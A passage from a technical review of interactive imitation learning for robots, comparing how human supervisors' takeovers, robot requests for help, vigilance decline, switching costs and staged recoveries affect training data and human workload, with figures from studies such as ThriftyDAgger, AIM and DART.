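Pronovost and colleagues tested needless and missed emergency stops separately. RIFT still landed 91% of the time when the supervisor needlessly stopped 90% of otherwise good attempts. Missed stops did even less harm, and RIFT succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the necessary stops. A random miss only lowers the average penalty, whereas a needless stop also ends the attempt, so the learner doesn't see what would have followed. Real supervisors probably don't miss errors at random, though. If someone never notices a certain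 kind of error, the learner is never penalized for it.

LfDI cannot recognise a needless takeover, because it assumes that people step in only after enough error has built up. If a driver brakes for no reason, LfDI treats the driving beforehand as bad. A rating of 1 limits the damage, because LfDI then compares that stretch only with driving from runs that had the lowest threshold. But a driver who wrongly expected a crash would probably choose 2 or 3.

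Ren and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing why the driver took over, and it keeps the car's own plans among the candidates. If the takeover was needless, the scorer can still choose the car's original plan. This depends on the scorer identifying a good plan from the scene alone. Its training data didn't show which takeovers were necessary, and it learned to give a lower score to the recorded path before every takeover, needed or not.

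Their method also assumes that a manoeuvre that worked late would be suitable earlier. A driver who notices a pedestrian at the last moment may swerve sharply, but would have steered gently with two more seconds to react. Shifting the recording earlier keeps the swerve sharp, unless the scorer ranks one of the car's own plans higher.

### Predicting when people will step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision itself. They assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s (here, higher is better), a person whose preferred action is a_h takes over with probability

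Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̂ − c).

Q̂ is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. The person's action is worth 5, they expect the robot's to be worth 2, and c is 1. The probability of a takeover is then Φ(2), or 98%. If the jar is plastic, a collision would matter less, so the person might expect the robot's action to be worth 4.5, and the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The jars are Korkmaz and Bıyık's illustration, but the values are invented.

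MILE trains one network as the robot's policy and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. It trains both to predict when takeovers happen, and also trains the policy to reproduce the corrections. The robot therefore also learns from periods when nobody steps in. With the second network, MILE could in principle treat a needless takeover as a sign of the person's low expectations rather than of a bad action. But Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate, and say that the effect of inaccurate ones still needs study.

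In simulation, the programmed supervisor took over according to the same model that was built into MILE, which gave MILE an advantage. In another test, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it fitted a block through a hole, and they were in control for roughly 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted "no takeover" or an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

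The formula considers only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. In an analysis of takeovers by eight people, Teegavarapu and colleagues found evidence that this limitation matters. The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but in the preceding steps the robot had stopped making progress or had started to lose ground.

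They therefore propose a model in which the chance of a takeover depends on

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}),

the change over the last k steps in V, the estimated value of the robot's situation. If the change is below a set limit, the person steps in with one probability, and otherwise with another. Some delay is unavoidable under this model, even for a supervisor who never looks away, because a lack of progress takes time to become visible.

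Teegavarapu and colleagues used their model as a simulated supervisor to rank six learning methods. The ranking exactly matched the one from tests with real people. Rankings from a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions and from one that stepped in at random matched less closely. The human tests involved only four people and two tasks, and the researchers had tuned the model on recorded human takeovers. Still, programs that step in at the first bad action probably do so too early to simulate people well.

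## The cost of watching and of being interrupted

A supervisor's load consists of acting, watching and switching between the two, and a method that reduces one of these often increases another. Suppose a supervisor steers a robot for 10 minutes of a one-hour session and watches it for the other 50. A study that counts only the supervisor's actions will record 10 minutes of work and leave out the watching. If the steering came in 60 short bursts, the study will also leave out the effort of getting back into the task 60 times.

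### How researchers measure the load

The supervisor's actions are the easiest part of the workload to measure, and most papers count them or divide them by all the actions in the dataset. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses this ratio, the intervention rate, as one of its measures of burden. Like the measure Liu and colleagues used for Sirius, the intervention rate leaves out the time spent watching.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) counts "expert-involved steps" so that its measure of the expert's effort includes watching. Under human gating, every step counts, because the expert has to monitor all of them. Under robot gating, only the steps for which the robot has called the expert count. The measure counts watching and steering equally, and it doesn't show whether the expert was alert or bored.

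Researchers measure switching by counting changes of control. A change takes little time and effort for someone already holding the joystick, but much more for someone who has to stop writing a report and walk across the laboratory.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Many studies average the six ratings, which can hide which ratings changed. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a new interface for steering a swarm lowered the average from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The paper suggests that mental demand and effort may have fallen while time pressure stayed similar, since the time limits were the same. People also fill in the questionnaire afterwards, from memory, and they can't report errors they never noticed.

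### How long attention lasts

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to monitor something and detect rare but critical events. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Over two hours, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025).

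The decline can start sooner. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, cites research in which most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites research in which it began within 5 minutes on a demanding task. Short tasks may show no decline. A decline is more likely when the task is undemanding and the events people are watching for are rare.

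*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that watching an automated car has the classic features of a vigilance task. Electronics360, a trade publication, describes a later experiment in which 60 people spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and braked itself. They had to watch for hazards the car couldn't detect, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during the drive. Eric Greenlee, the psychologist who led the study, says in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers need to stay alert and ready to take over, but don't, and that they get worse at it over time.

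A decline of that size would matter in robot training. Take the hypothetical robot that would crash in 5% of its runs without help, and suppose its supervisor at first prevents 90% of those crashes. If the supervisor's success rate falls by 7% to 21% of its starting value, they will prevent only 84% to 71% of the crashes, and the crash risk per run will rise from 0.5% to between 0.8% and 1.4%.

Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. People may become less able to tell a critical event from a harmless one, or they may still see the difference but want more evidence before they respond. Hemmerich and colleagues report that several recent studies favour the second explanation, together with brief lapses of attention. The two explanations imply different errors in the training data. A supervisor who can no longer tell good driving from bad will miss errors and also take over needlessly.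 One who has become more cautious about responding will take over less often and later, so the data will contain fewer needless corrections and more late ones.

Watching also takes effort. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, one family of theories attributes the decline to the stress and mental demands of the monitoring itself. The drivers in the 40-minute experiment experienced high workload and stress, although they had no controls to operate.

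Training a robot probably becomes more like a vigilance task as the robot improves. An early policy makes constant mistakes that keep the supervisor busy, but a later one may run for half an hour without an error, leaving the supervisor in much the same position as the radar operator. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a shape-sorting robot showed no such decline, but their poorly performing robot made frequent errors. The driving studies are a closer match for late training, though the people in them weren't teaching the car.

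### A formula for interruptions

If people are bad at watching for long periods, the robot could call them when it needs help and leave them alone otherwise. Robot-gated methods do this, at the price of interrupting whatever else the person is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of context switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the supervisor carries out, and L is the latency of one switch, measured in the time it takes to carry out one action. Latency includes stopping the other task, getting hold of the controls and working out what the robot is doing.

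In their example, a supervisor takes over ten times for two actions each. Every takeover needs a switch at the start and another at the end, so the burden is 20L + 20. If the supervisor instead takes over twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. With L = 5, the first burden is 120 units of time and the second is 40, for the same 20 actions. With L = 0, both are 20.

The formula has no term for watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods. Adding w·M could account for watching, where M is the number of steps the person watches without acting and w is the burden of watching a step relative to acting in one. If watching is a fifth as burdensome as acting, 1,000 watched steps add 200 units, more than the whole burden in either version of the example. There is no agreed value for w, and the research on vigilance suggests it would change over a session.

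### SafeDAgger and the prediction of disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger partly because labelling every state, as DAgger requires, easily exhausts a human driver. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If it predicts a large difference, the expert drives and the computer stores the expert's actions. Otherwise the learner drives and nobody labels anything. Unlike EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule, the second network doesn't need the expert's command at every step.

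The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program that could read the positions of the other cars, while the learner saw only a camera image. The threshold was set so that the classifier would mark roughly 20% of the initial training states as unsafe. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly on three test tracks. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labels, which were for states chosen at random from those the car had visited. SafeDAgger's labels were therefore more useful on average.

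The classifier also worked as a safeguard. Even a policy trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly when the program could take over on the classifier's signal. The program took over 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to start and end a takeover, so when the predicted difference hovers around the threshold, control goes back and forth between the learner and the expert. A takeover can then last only one step, a thirtieth of a second in this simulator, which is no problem for a program but would bother a person.

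### LazyDAgger's two thresholds

LazyDAgger uses a high threshold to start a takeover and a lower one to end it, so that control doesn't keep switching between the human and the robot. A thermostat similarly avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

In an invented example, the learner's action differs from the supervisor's by 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 over eight steps. With a single threshold of 0.5, the supervisor acts in steps 2, 4 and 6, which takes six switches for three actions. With a starting threshold of 0.5 and an ending threshold of 0.1, the supervisor takes over in step 2 and hands back control after step 8, which takes two switches for seven actions. The burdens are 6L + 3 and 2L + 7. They are equal at L = 1, and if switching is any slower, the single long takeover is a smaller burden.

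Once the supervisor is in control, LazyDAgger also stops relying on the classifier and instead compares the supervisor's actions directly with what the learner would have done. During takeovers, it adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the data cover more of the surrounding states.

Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated walking robots, using an already trained policy as the supervisor. In the table, the cutoff latency is the value of L above which LazyDAgger has the lower burden.

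| Robot | Reduction in context switches | Cutoff latency |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

For the Ant, LazyDAgger saves time only if a switch takes longer than 7.6 actions, because its takeovers are so much longer. The experiments can't show whether a real switch takes that long, because a simulated supervisor switches instantly.

A human supervisor took part in a test with a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The policy didn't learn during this test, which compared only the rules for switching. Over ten attempts each, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches, 34 human actions and 2 successes. LazyDAgger's led to 21 switches, 43 human actions and 8 successes. The cutoff latency is the extra actions divided by the switches saved:

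(43 − 34) / (53 − 21) ≈ 0.28.

LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger if switching control takes even a third as long as one action, which is a safe assumption for a person. SafeDAgger also often handed control back before the supervisor had moved the cloth past the difficult part. Five of its eight failures came from running out of moves.

### ThriftyDAgger's budget

ThriftyDAgger replaces predicted disagreement with the tests of novelty and risk described earlier, and sets both thresholds to match how often the supervisor is willing to help. A takeover ends only when the learner's action differs from the supervisor's by less than the average difference in states the supervisor has visited, and the estimated risk is below its median over the states the robot has visited. This strict rule makes takeovers longer and rarer, as in LazyDAgger.

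Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A person made corrections with a keyboard. Each method ran for 10,000 steps, starting from the same 30 demonstrations. The count of human steps in the table does not include these demonstrations.

| | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Attempts completed during training | Success of the final policy alone |
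|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |

The budget in this experiment was 1%, but the person controlled the arm for 42% of the steps. The budget limits how often the robot may hand over control, not how long the person must keep it. The average takeover lasted 49 steps, compared with fewer than 5 for SafeDAgger.

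With L = 5 and two switches per takeover, the formula gives a burden of about 4,990 for ThriftyDAgger, 4,880 for SafeDAgger, 2,950 for HG-DAgger and 1,820 for LazyDAgger. But the HG-DAgger supervisor also watched 8,295 steps without acting. If watching a step is more than about a quarter as burdensome as acting in one, HG-DAgger's total burden is higher than ThriftyDAgger's.

ThriftyDAgger's policy also had 2.4 times as many corrections to learn from as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its higher success rate. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger used 47% more human steps than HG-DAgger, and its final policy did about equally well (52% against 56%). The gap in human steps was smaller on a real surgical robot winding a cable around four pegs, where ThriftyDAgger used 347 and HG-DAgger 301. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that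 could easily be chance.

### Ten people, three robots and a memory game

The same paper includes a user study comparing constant watching with different amounts of interruption. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no knowledge of robotics, each supervised three simulated arms doing the ring task. They used all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each.

With the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory game, matching pairs of face-down cards. When a robot needed help, they heard a chime, switched screens and steered it with the keyboard until it no longer needed them. If several robots needed help at once, their requests formed a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game to play. They watched all three robots on video and decided for themselves when to step in.

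| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Rings threaded | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time spent steering (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session (seconds) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of work done. Participants using it threaded 80% more rings and found 58% more pairs of cards than with the next best methods, while steering for less time. With HG-DAgger they had to stay attentive for the full 793 seconds, more than twice as long as they spent steering with ThriftyDAgger. Part of that difference arose because showing three robots at once slowed the simulation.

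After trying all four methods, participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 to 5. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger higher on both than LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which scored about the same. With HG-DAgger, they found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. SafeDAgger frustrated them because they could hardly make progress in the game and seemed to keep having to help the robots in very similar situations. These participants preferred a few long takeovers to constant watching or frequent interruption.

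Subtracting average steering time from average session length leaves about 165 seconds for the card game under SafeDAgger, 194 under LazyDAgger and 260 under ThriftyDAgger. Participants therefore found roughly 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs per free minute. They found more pairs under ThriftyDAgger than under LazyDAgger mostly because they had a third more free time, and partly because they played faster. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but they played at almost the same speed. The interruptions seem to have annoyed people more than they slowed them down, and neither the burden formula nor the timings measure annoyance.

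The study is small, and the questionnaire covered only two of the six NASA-TLX scales. Participants answered it once, at the end, so they compared the sessions from memory. HG-DAgger's poor ratings are for watching three robots, and watching one might be much easier. Each session lasted 10 to 13 minutes, which is long enough for attention to begin to slip in some tasks but much shorter than a working day of robot supervision.

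### Newer rules for asking

ThriftyDAgger's novelty test can keep triggering requests for help in states that the learner has already mastered, and it can miss the learner's errors in familiar states. Cai, Peng and Zhou's Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead learns to predict when an expert would step in. After two warm-up drives in which the expert decides when to take over, AIM trains a network to score actions. The target score is −1 for the expert's action in a state, and +1 for the learner's action if it clearly differs from the expert's. A high score for the learner's next action triggers a request for help.

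As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so the scores fall and it asks for help less often. Training also passes scores back from later states to earlier ones, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this step, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 expert-involved steps in that simulator.

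| | Steps under expert control | All steps | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time, so AIM's learner nearly matched it. In a second simulation, a grid of rooms, AIM reached a 63% success rate with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

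A trained network acted as the expert throughout, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human experiments as a limitation. They in effect set w = 1 and L = 0, which treats watching as equal in work to driving and interruptions as no work at all. That favours robot-gated methods in general, though it doesn't explain AIM's lead over the other two. AIM's car also drove about 5,800 steps with nobody watching, which is harmless in a simulator but would not be on a road.

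*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested automatic requests for help with a real operator and a two-armed robot. The system stores camera images and actions from successful attempts. Five times a second, it looks for stored images similar to the current view and compares the robot's planned actions with those recorded alongside them. If either the view or the plan is too unusual in two checks in a row, the operator takes over. While the operator works, the system keeps checking what the policy would do, and it returns control to the policy once the plans pass a stricter test.

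The operator steers with a second pair of arms, which move along with the robot's while the policy is in control. The operator therefore doesn't have to align the two pairs before taking over, which should keep the delay short.

Tang and Zhi compared automatic switching with letting an operator decide when to take and return control. The table shows averages over seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, after two rounds of corrections.

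| Training data | Success | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| The same plus ten more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| The same plus takeovers, operator decides | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| The same plus takeovers, system decides | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Each success rate combines 175 test runs, so the 11-point advantage of automatic switching is unlikely to be due to chance in testing. Chance in training is harder to rule out, and switching timed by the operator did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage mainly to returning control to the robot earlier. Operators tend to keep control for a while after fixing a problem, which adds data on things the robot could already do.

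The figures measure only the time the operator spent in control and leave out the time spent paying attention. If the operator could do something else between requests, the true saving would be much larger than the 57 seconds in the table. If the operator stood at the controls throughout, the system reduced how much they had to act but they still had to watch the whole time.

### Missed requests and needless ones

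Under human gating, the supervisor watches the robot and decides when to step in, so the robot doesn't have to detect its own mistakes. Under robot gating, the supervisor is looking elsewhere and steps in only when the robot signals for help, so mistakes it doesn't detect go uncorrected. The ring-threading experiment shows the effect. All 83 training attempts succeeded with HG-DAgger, but 30 of 67 failed with LazyDAgger, although a person was available to help. These failures happened in simulation, but similar failures by a physical robot could injure people or damage fragile objects.

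Asking more readily reduces these failures but interrupts people for nothing. Whether a request is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the robot will fail without help, the harm H that a failure would do, and the cost of a takeover of n actions. If the takeover would prevent the failure, and the value of the training data is left aside, the robot should ask when

p·H > 2L + n.

Suppose L = 5 and n = 10, so a takeover takes 20 units. If a failure means a dropped towel that takes 40 units to put right, the robot should ask for help only when failure is more likely than not. If a failure means a repair that takes 2,000 units, the robot should ask once the probability of failure reaches 1%. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 requests will be unnecessary.

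As the learner improves, a larger share of requests for help are needless. Suppose a monitor predicts 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless situations. If 100 situations in 1,000 lead to failure, it makes 90 useful requests and 45 needless ones. Once the learner fails in only 10 of 1,000, the same monitor makes 9 useful requests and about 50 needless ones. A person who has answered five needless requests in a row may well be slower to answer the next.

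Tang and Zhi measured both kinds of error as the robot opened a box. They moved the box 5 centimetres in ten runs, to make the robot's grasp fail, and left it alone in ten others. They compared their system with LazyDAgger and with RND-DAgger, which asks for help in novel states and comes from *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*.

| | Failures that led to a timely request | Normal runs with a needless request |
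|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 90% |

RND-DAgger also made so many extra requests in the runs with the moved box that only 16% of its requests in those runs were valid. AutoIntervene's perfect score is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures could also get a perfect score in just ten runs. The test covered only one kind of disturbance on one task, and Tang and Zhi had to adapt the two older methods to a type of policy that plans many actions ahead.

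Part of the difficulty is that the usual warning signs don't measure the need for help. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned and the expert intervened, but the learner's networks produced similar outputs, so a test of uncertainty gave no warning. Later in training, the same test triggered a request for help on a bend that the learner could handle. People also choose freely between equally good actions, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right, which makes the learner look uncertain although either way works.

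A request also has to come early enough. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted slowly when an automated car prompted them to resume control, and in which they had lost track of the situation around them. Zhang and Cho trained a version of their classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend. Test drivers in California needed nearly that long to take control, even though they were already sitting behind the wheel. Predicting further ahead would give people more time but make the predictions less accurate and false alarms more frequent.

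### One person, many robots

Robot gating offers the largest saving when one person supervises several robots, since nobody can watch a hundred of them. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study how to share a few supervisors among many robots that all run the same policy. They measure success by the return on human effort, which is

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + human time)

for M people and N robots. In their experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1.

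Their method sends people first to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to those that are uncertain, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because the initial policy would soon get them stuck again and people's time is better spent steering the other robots and producing training data.

With 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, this way of assigning help achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the others. It also did best in a test with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two human supervisors, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues attribute this partly to people choosing arbitrarily between equally good actions, which made the robots' uncertainty a poorer guide to where help was needed.

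These figures come from a model in which supervisors always know what is going on and can move between robots without delay. Including the burden of switching would change the results considerably. In the test with real arms, a takeover could be as short as three actions. With L = 5, such a takeover would count as 13 units, 10 of them for switching.

Switching also limits how many robots one person can look after. Suppose each robot works alone for 100 steps and then needs 10 steps of help. If switching is instant, one person can serve at most 11 robots, because each robot needs them for 10 of every 110 steps. With L = 5, each robot needs them for 20 of every 120 steps, and the limit falls to 6. Both limits assume that requests never coincide, so in practice robots would have to wait for help even when their number was well below the limit. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, participants with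 only three robots steered for 51% to 67% of the steps.

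## Getting recovery data with less human work and less risk

When a robot requests help, a person still has to rescue it from a situation caused by a weak learner. Recovery data can also come from problems that somebody creates on purpose, and a program can make some of the corrections.

### Disturbing the expert

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds the small mistakes that demonstrations usually lack. The supervisor steers the robot throughout, but the computer adds random noise to each command before the robot carries it out. For example, a pilot who means to fly straight drifts slightly left, notices, and steers back. The computer stores the pilot's command without the noise, so the data include examples of how to recover from small errors.

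Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the noise to the errors they expect from the learner:

1. The supervisor gives some demonstrations, with little or no noise.
2. The computer trains a policy on them and compares its commands with the supervisor's.
3. The computer gives the noise the same pattern as these differences and scales it to a guess of the finished policy's error.
4. The supervisor gives more demonstrations under this noise, and the computer retrains on everything.

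Steps 2 to 4 can repeat. If d is the difference between the two commands at one step, written as a vector, the pattern is the average of ddᵀ over all steps, a covariance matrix Σ̂. The noise then has covariance

Σ = αΣ̂ / (T × tr Σ̂),

where T is the number of steps, tr Σ̂ is the variance summed over all directions, and α is the expected total squared error in a run. For an arm that can turn and extend, a learner that errs mainly in turning leads to noise mainly in turning. If a drone's learner is typically off by 0.1 metres per second, setting α to three times the measured total error gives noise of √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17 metres per second. The multiplier is there because a policy usually makes larger errors on its own states than on the supervisor's.

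Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's trajectories and the learner's. The proof is weak evidence of how much the noise helps, because without noise the divergence is infinite whenever the two policies disagree, so any amount of noise satisfies the proof. In simulation, noise of equal size in every direction did poorly.

Fitted noise did as well as DAgger on four simulated walking robots, with a trained policy as the supervisor. During data collection on the humanoid, adding noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%. DAgger's policies earned over 80% less than the supervisor did without noise, which probably means the humanoid fell often.

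Four people with robotics experience then taught a real Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions in varying order. Policies trained by cloning succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained with noise at three times the measured error and 72% at six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the supervisors, but with 20 tests per policy, chance could explain that 7-point gap. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 30-point gain over cloning, although that result comes from only four people.

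DART reduces the danger because a half-trained policy never controls the robot during data collection. It also lets supervisors see the effect of their commands. However, they have to control the robot throughout every demonstration, and it doesn't follow their commands exactly. Laskey and colleagues expect this to be easier than relabelling, but they didn't measure workload or have people try DAgger on the same task.

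The proof also assumes that noise doesn't change how the supervisor steers, but Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of people. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) also calls DART's assumption about how demonstrators perform under disturbance a key limitation. Strong noise might make people overcorrect, as might DAgger's random switching of control between human and robot.

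### Mistakes that noise doesn't imitate

DART draws new noise at every step, so pushes to the left and to the right largely cancel. Suppose the noise is typically 0.2 metres per second and the drone receives ten commands a second. After three seconds without any correction, the noise will have moved it sideways by about

0.2 × 0.1 × √30 ≈ 0.11 metres.

A learner that constantly drifts left at 0.2 metres per second would be 0.6 metres off course after three seconds. DART also uses the same noise pattern for the whole task, so it can't reproduce an error specific to one situation, such as always choosing the wrong side of the second tree. Its data cover small slips around a good path but few of the learner's characteristic mistakes.

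Tasks with several good solutions cause a different problem. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) points out that DART assumes a single best action in each state. If the pilot passes a tree on the left and the learner would have passed it on the right, DART counts a harmless difference as a large error and increases the noise.

An expert's memory can also complicate the use of noise. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise with a scripted expert whose actions depended on earlier events, as people's often do. The recorded signals then contained traces of the noise, which can hide what the expert was trying to do. The noise improved performance only at some settings.

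There is still a theoretical case for disturbing the expert. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on its end, a small error grows on its own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that in the worst case, no method that learns only from an undisturbed expert can prevent errors from growing exponentially in such a system. Adding noise to the expert's commands is about the simplest way to get other data.

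A second person can create larger disturbances than DART's noise does. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person steered a robot arm towards a piece of fruit while another moved the fruit or the plate, or changed the instruction halfway through. At a table height that forced the robot to work near the limit of its reach, the resulting policy succeeded 72% of the time, against 13% for a policy trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. However, only the disturbed demonstrations included different table heights, so the improvement can't be credited to the disturbances alone.

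Each disturbed episode took 40 seconds, plus 15 seconds of labelling, compared with 25 and 10 seconds for an ordinary demonstration. Disturbed episodes contain more frames, so Huang and colleagues calculate that both methods need about 46 milliseconds of human time per recorded frame. However, they count the time of the two people in a disturbed episode as one person's. If the second person is busy for the whole episode, the human time rises to about 79 milliseconds per frame, 70% more than for ordinary demonstrations.

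### Recoveries from staged failures

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. People can also produce recoveries deliberately. In *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a person repeatedly sets up a failure, such as a badly stacked cube, and fixes it with their own hands while a camera records from their point of view. People recorded about 516 recoveries an hour this way, compared with 49 an hour when steering a robot.

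Hands don't move like grippers, so the robot can't simply copy these recordings. Instead, the network learns from them to recognise when a situation needs correcting and how much movement the correction still requires. It learns which direction to move and how to handle contact from a smaller set of recoveries on the robot. The table shows average success on four tabletop tasks, with each figure based on 80 tests.

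| Data added to 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | Success from a staged failure | Success from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.5% |
| 300 human recoveries | 8.8% | 42.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Both, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Both, with EgoRecovery's training method | 85.0% | 80.0% |

At the measured rates, the 50 robot recoveries take about an hour and the 300 human ones another 35 minutes. Spending all that time on robot recoveries would produce about 80, and a policy trained on 80 recovered from 60% of failures. The robot recoveries remain necessary, though. With 20 of them and 600 human ones, which take about as long to collect, success was 75%.

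Staging failures saves human time and avoids running a half-trained policy, but people have to guess how the robot will fail. Ge and colleagues tested recovery from the same kinds of failure that people had staged, so their results don't show what happens when the guess is wrong. Hu and colleagues doubt that such guesses work well, because different policies make different mistakes.

They therefore let the policy run and have an operator take over when failure seems close. The operator first brings the robot back to a familiar position, guided by a heat map of where the grippers went during the demonstrations. The operator then completes the current step of the task, and the attempt ends. Zhu and colleagues' system rewinds the robot automatically, whereas here the robot is also meant to learn the way back.

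Backing out is usually easier than completing a precise step from an awkward position, and it allows another try. Suppose each attempt to get a hanger into a collar works half the time and the robot always manages to back out. With three tries, it succeeds

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of the time, although it takes longer. After 5 hours of training data, the policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 tests. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, and the 5 hours leave out the time operators spent watching attempts that went wrong only late or not at all. This method reduces the amount of data people have to produce, but someone still has to watch, and a weak learner still has to get into trouble.

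In simulation, people can work on a learner's actual failures without waiting for them to happen. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, describes reloading failed attempts at the point of failure so that a person could steer the robot out. Nearly every failure could become a recovery task of 15 to 30 seconds. On one task, setting up a coffee station, the average score rose from 0.267 to 0.367 with 70 such recoveries, but this could be chance (p = 0.13). The method is limited to simulation because a physical scene cannot be reloaded after a failure.

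People can also collect recoveries that the robot turns out not to need. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning clothes-folding robot whose developer concentrated on takeovers from the hardest starting positions, but most garments in the final round started in easier positions. The developer suspects that practising clean folds would have earned the robot a higher score.

### A program as assistant expert

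Easy-IIL gives most of the supervisor's steering to a program called an assistant expert. A person steers the robot through the task once and marks which parts of the movement are in open space and which are close to an object. In later attempts, vision software finds the object, matches points on it with the demonstration, and calculates how far it has moved and turned. Close to the object, the assistant moves and turns the recorded path by the same amount, so if a cup is 10 centimetres further left, the robot grasps 10 centimetres further left. In open space, the assistant steers the robot in a straight line to the start of the next movement close to an object.

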